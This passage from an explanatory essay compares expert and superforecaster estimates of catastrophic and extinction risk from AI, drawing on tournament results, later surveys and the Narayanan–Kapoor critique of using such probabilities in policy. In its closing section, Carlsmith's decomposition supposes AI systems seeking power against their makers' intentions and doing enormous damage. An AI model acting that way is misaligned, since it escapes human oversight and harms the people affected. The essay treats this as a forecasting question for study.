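Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, though that group had only five members. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, these lower figures deserve more weight. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members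 often discuss forecasts together.

The format in which people state such low risks may affect their estimates even more than who they are. In a survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expects the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this. Even an effect one ten-thousandth as large would change their estimates by a factor of 100.

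The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. This time the institute asked both sides to look for questions about the near future whose answers ought to change their minds.

### The first results

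By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those questions were about AI progress, and the answers surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
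|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four likelihood ratios favours the experts, by between 2 and 4 to 1. The results are far from independent, because all of them reflect rapid progress in language models. The combined ratio is therefore probably much closer to the single-question figures than to the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give. The experts still deserve more trust than the superforecasters about how fast AI improves.

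It is less clear that the experts deserve more trust than the superforecasters about how dangerous AI is. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who accepted the experts' view of AI progress would therefore have moved towards the experts' estimate of the risk, but their median would still have been one sixth of the experts'.

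Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but not on other subjects, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Short-run scores can therefore mislead, because someone who always predicts that nothing will happen scores very well until an event occurs.

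Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most important result for estimates of catastrophe. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from another survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

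### What experts say about harm in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June. One question, which comes close to the working definition of a catastrophe, asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The threshold for deaths is almost the same as California's, but the threshold for damage is a hundred times higher.

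The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest figure, so their scepticism in 2022 applied only to the most extreme outcomes, not to danger from AI in general. Experts and superforecasters both thought the most likely causes of such an event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

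Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event would come by 2031, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a chance of about 16% by that date, or roughly 3% a year. Four years without such an event are very weak evidence against that rate.

The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if progress is slow and systems remain capable assistants, and a 10% chance if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Most of the panel's concern therefore depends on abilities that the systems in the current record do not have.

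Other surveys give much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. Results would count as catastrophic if they included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that five risks would still exceed 10% with practical countermeasures.

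These numbers are hard to reconcile with the LEAP panel's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophic result by 2030 would be 85%, while LEAP's experts gave about 16% by 2031 for an event that might kill as few as 50. Part of the difference is that Noetel's list includes unemployment and environmental harm, which could cost $100 billion gradually, without any single incident. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. But Noetel's experts may also have judged each risk without considering what their answers implied together.

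AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 edition, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking the question in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that people have misunderstood its methods and so underestimate how robust they are, partly because the group had described them too briefly. The results of the 2024 edition had not yet been published when she wrote this in October 2025.

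Careful wording does not prevent every mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented one result as the probability of an outcome, although the question had asked panelists to predict what other panelists would say. The institute corrected the error after readers objected.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction through AI. They do not object to such forecasts as research. But they think a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a probability nobody can explain is not a justification.

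An insurer can justify a price by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable set of past cases for extinction through AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people or lose control of it. Zach Freitas-Groff's estimates support this objection because they ranged from almost zero to 67% depending on the comparison.

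A theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because they know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency. No comparable theory connects small AI failures to large ones, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament were the same speculation that anyone might offer.

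Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to whether their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their methods give different answers to only one question in a hundred, and the difference is tiny. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

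Their conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers is too strong, because the huge numbers of questions required come largely from the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An organisation could realistically collect that many, and the Forecasting Research Institute is working on ways to improve forecasts of low probabilities. Such a test would still use ordinary rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that skill at predicting those might not extend to AI.

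They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and they spend their careers among others who agree. Also, under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure towards the top of the plausible range.

Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion applies more to the experts in the tournament than to the superforecasters, few of whom had attended an effective altruism meeting. They concede that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but argue that possible exaggeration matters more because those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof.

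One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast without a reference class or a tested theory. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked why governments should not also require policies to do more good than harm if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because a government that declines to act also relies on an estimate of the risk, even if it never states one.

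The disagreement over numbers may also matter less in practice than it seems. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but that was almost 90 times their figure for natural causes. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among global dangers, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. So a modest increase in research funding made sense to both groups, although their estimates differed by a factor of eight. Stopping AI development would cost far more, and the case for it depends much more on whose estimate is right.

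Another reader argued that estimates of AI risk lack a common baseline, a problem that better forecasters would not solve. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. Forecasters can't make the equivalent assumption about AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. Two people who both say "5%" may therefore be assuming very different efforts to prevent the disaster, and neither figure shows how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

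Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are weaker for smaller disasters. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks provide some reference class for an event that kills 50 people, and the LEAP forecasts about such events will prove right or wrong within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of economic and social effects. Because experts and superforecasters agree on this question, the result depends less on which group a government consults, though their agreement does not prove that their answers are right.

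### What carries over from reactors

AI forecasters can copy most of the procedure that NUREG-1150 established. They can choose people who disagree, train them, record their reasons and publish the full range of answers. The 2022 tournament did much of this, and SaferAI used formal elicitation in its model of ransomware attacks.

They can also break the question down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways their makers did not intend and do enormous damage. He gave 65% to the development of suitable systems, 80% to strong incentives to use them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 65% to some of those in use going wrong on this scale. The product is

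0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Splitting an estimate into smaller questions shows a critic where to disagree, but it does not make the total more accurate. If each of Carlsmith's figures should be half as large, the total falls to 0.8%. The nuclear experts could check their answers against experiments on steam, steel and concrete, but only some of Carlsmith's answers can be tested before the AI systems exist.

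Cooke's weights are harder to apply to AI. Calibration questions about AI are easy to write, such as questions about next year's test scores or the number of security incidents that companies will report. But the tournament's participants held similar views on long-term risk whether or not their short-run forecasts were accurate, so weighting them by short-run accuracy would barely have changed the combined estimate or the disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

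Nobody has yet shown that short-run accuracy is a good guide to the long run, though the lack of correlation does not prove that it is worthless. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, when the institute can check whether the most accurate forecasters over two or three years were also the most accurate over eight. Even then, the institute will have measured their skill only on events that people survived and could count.
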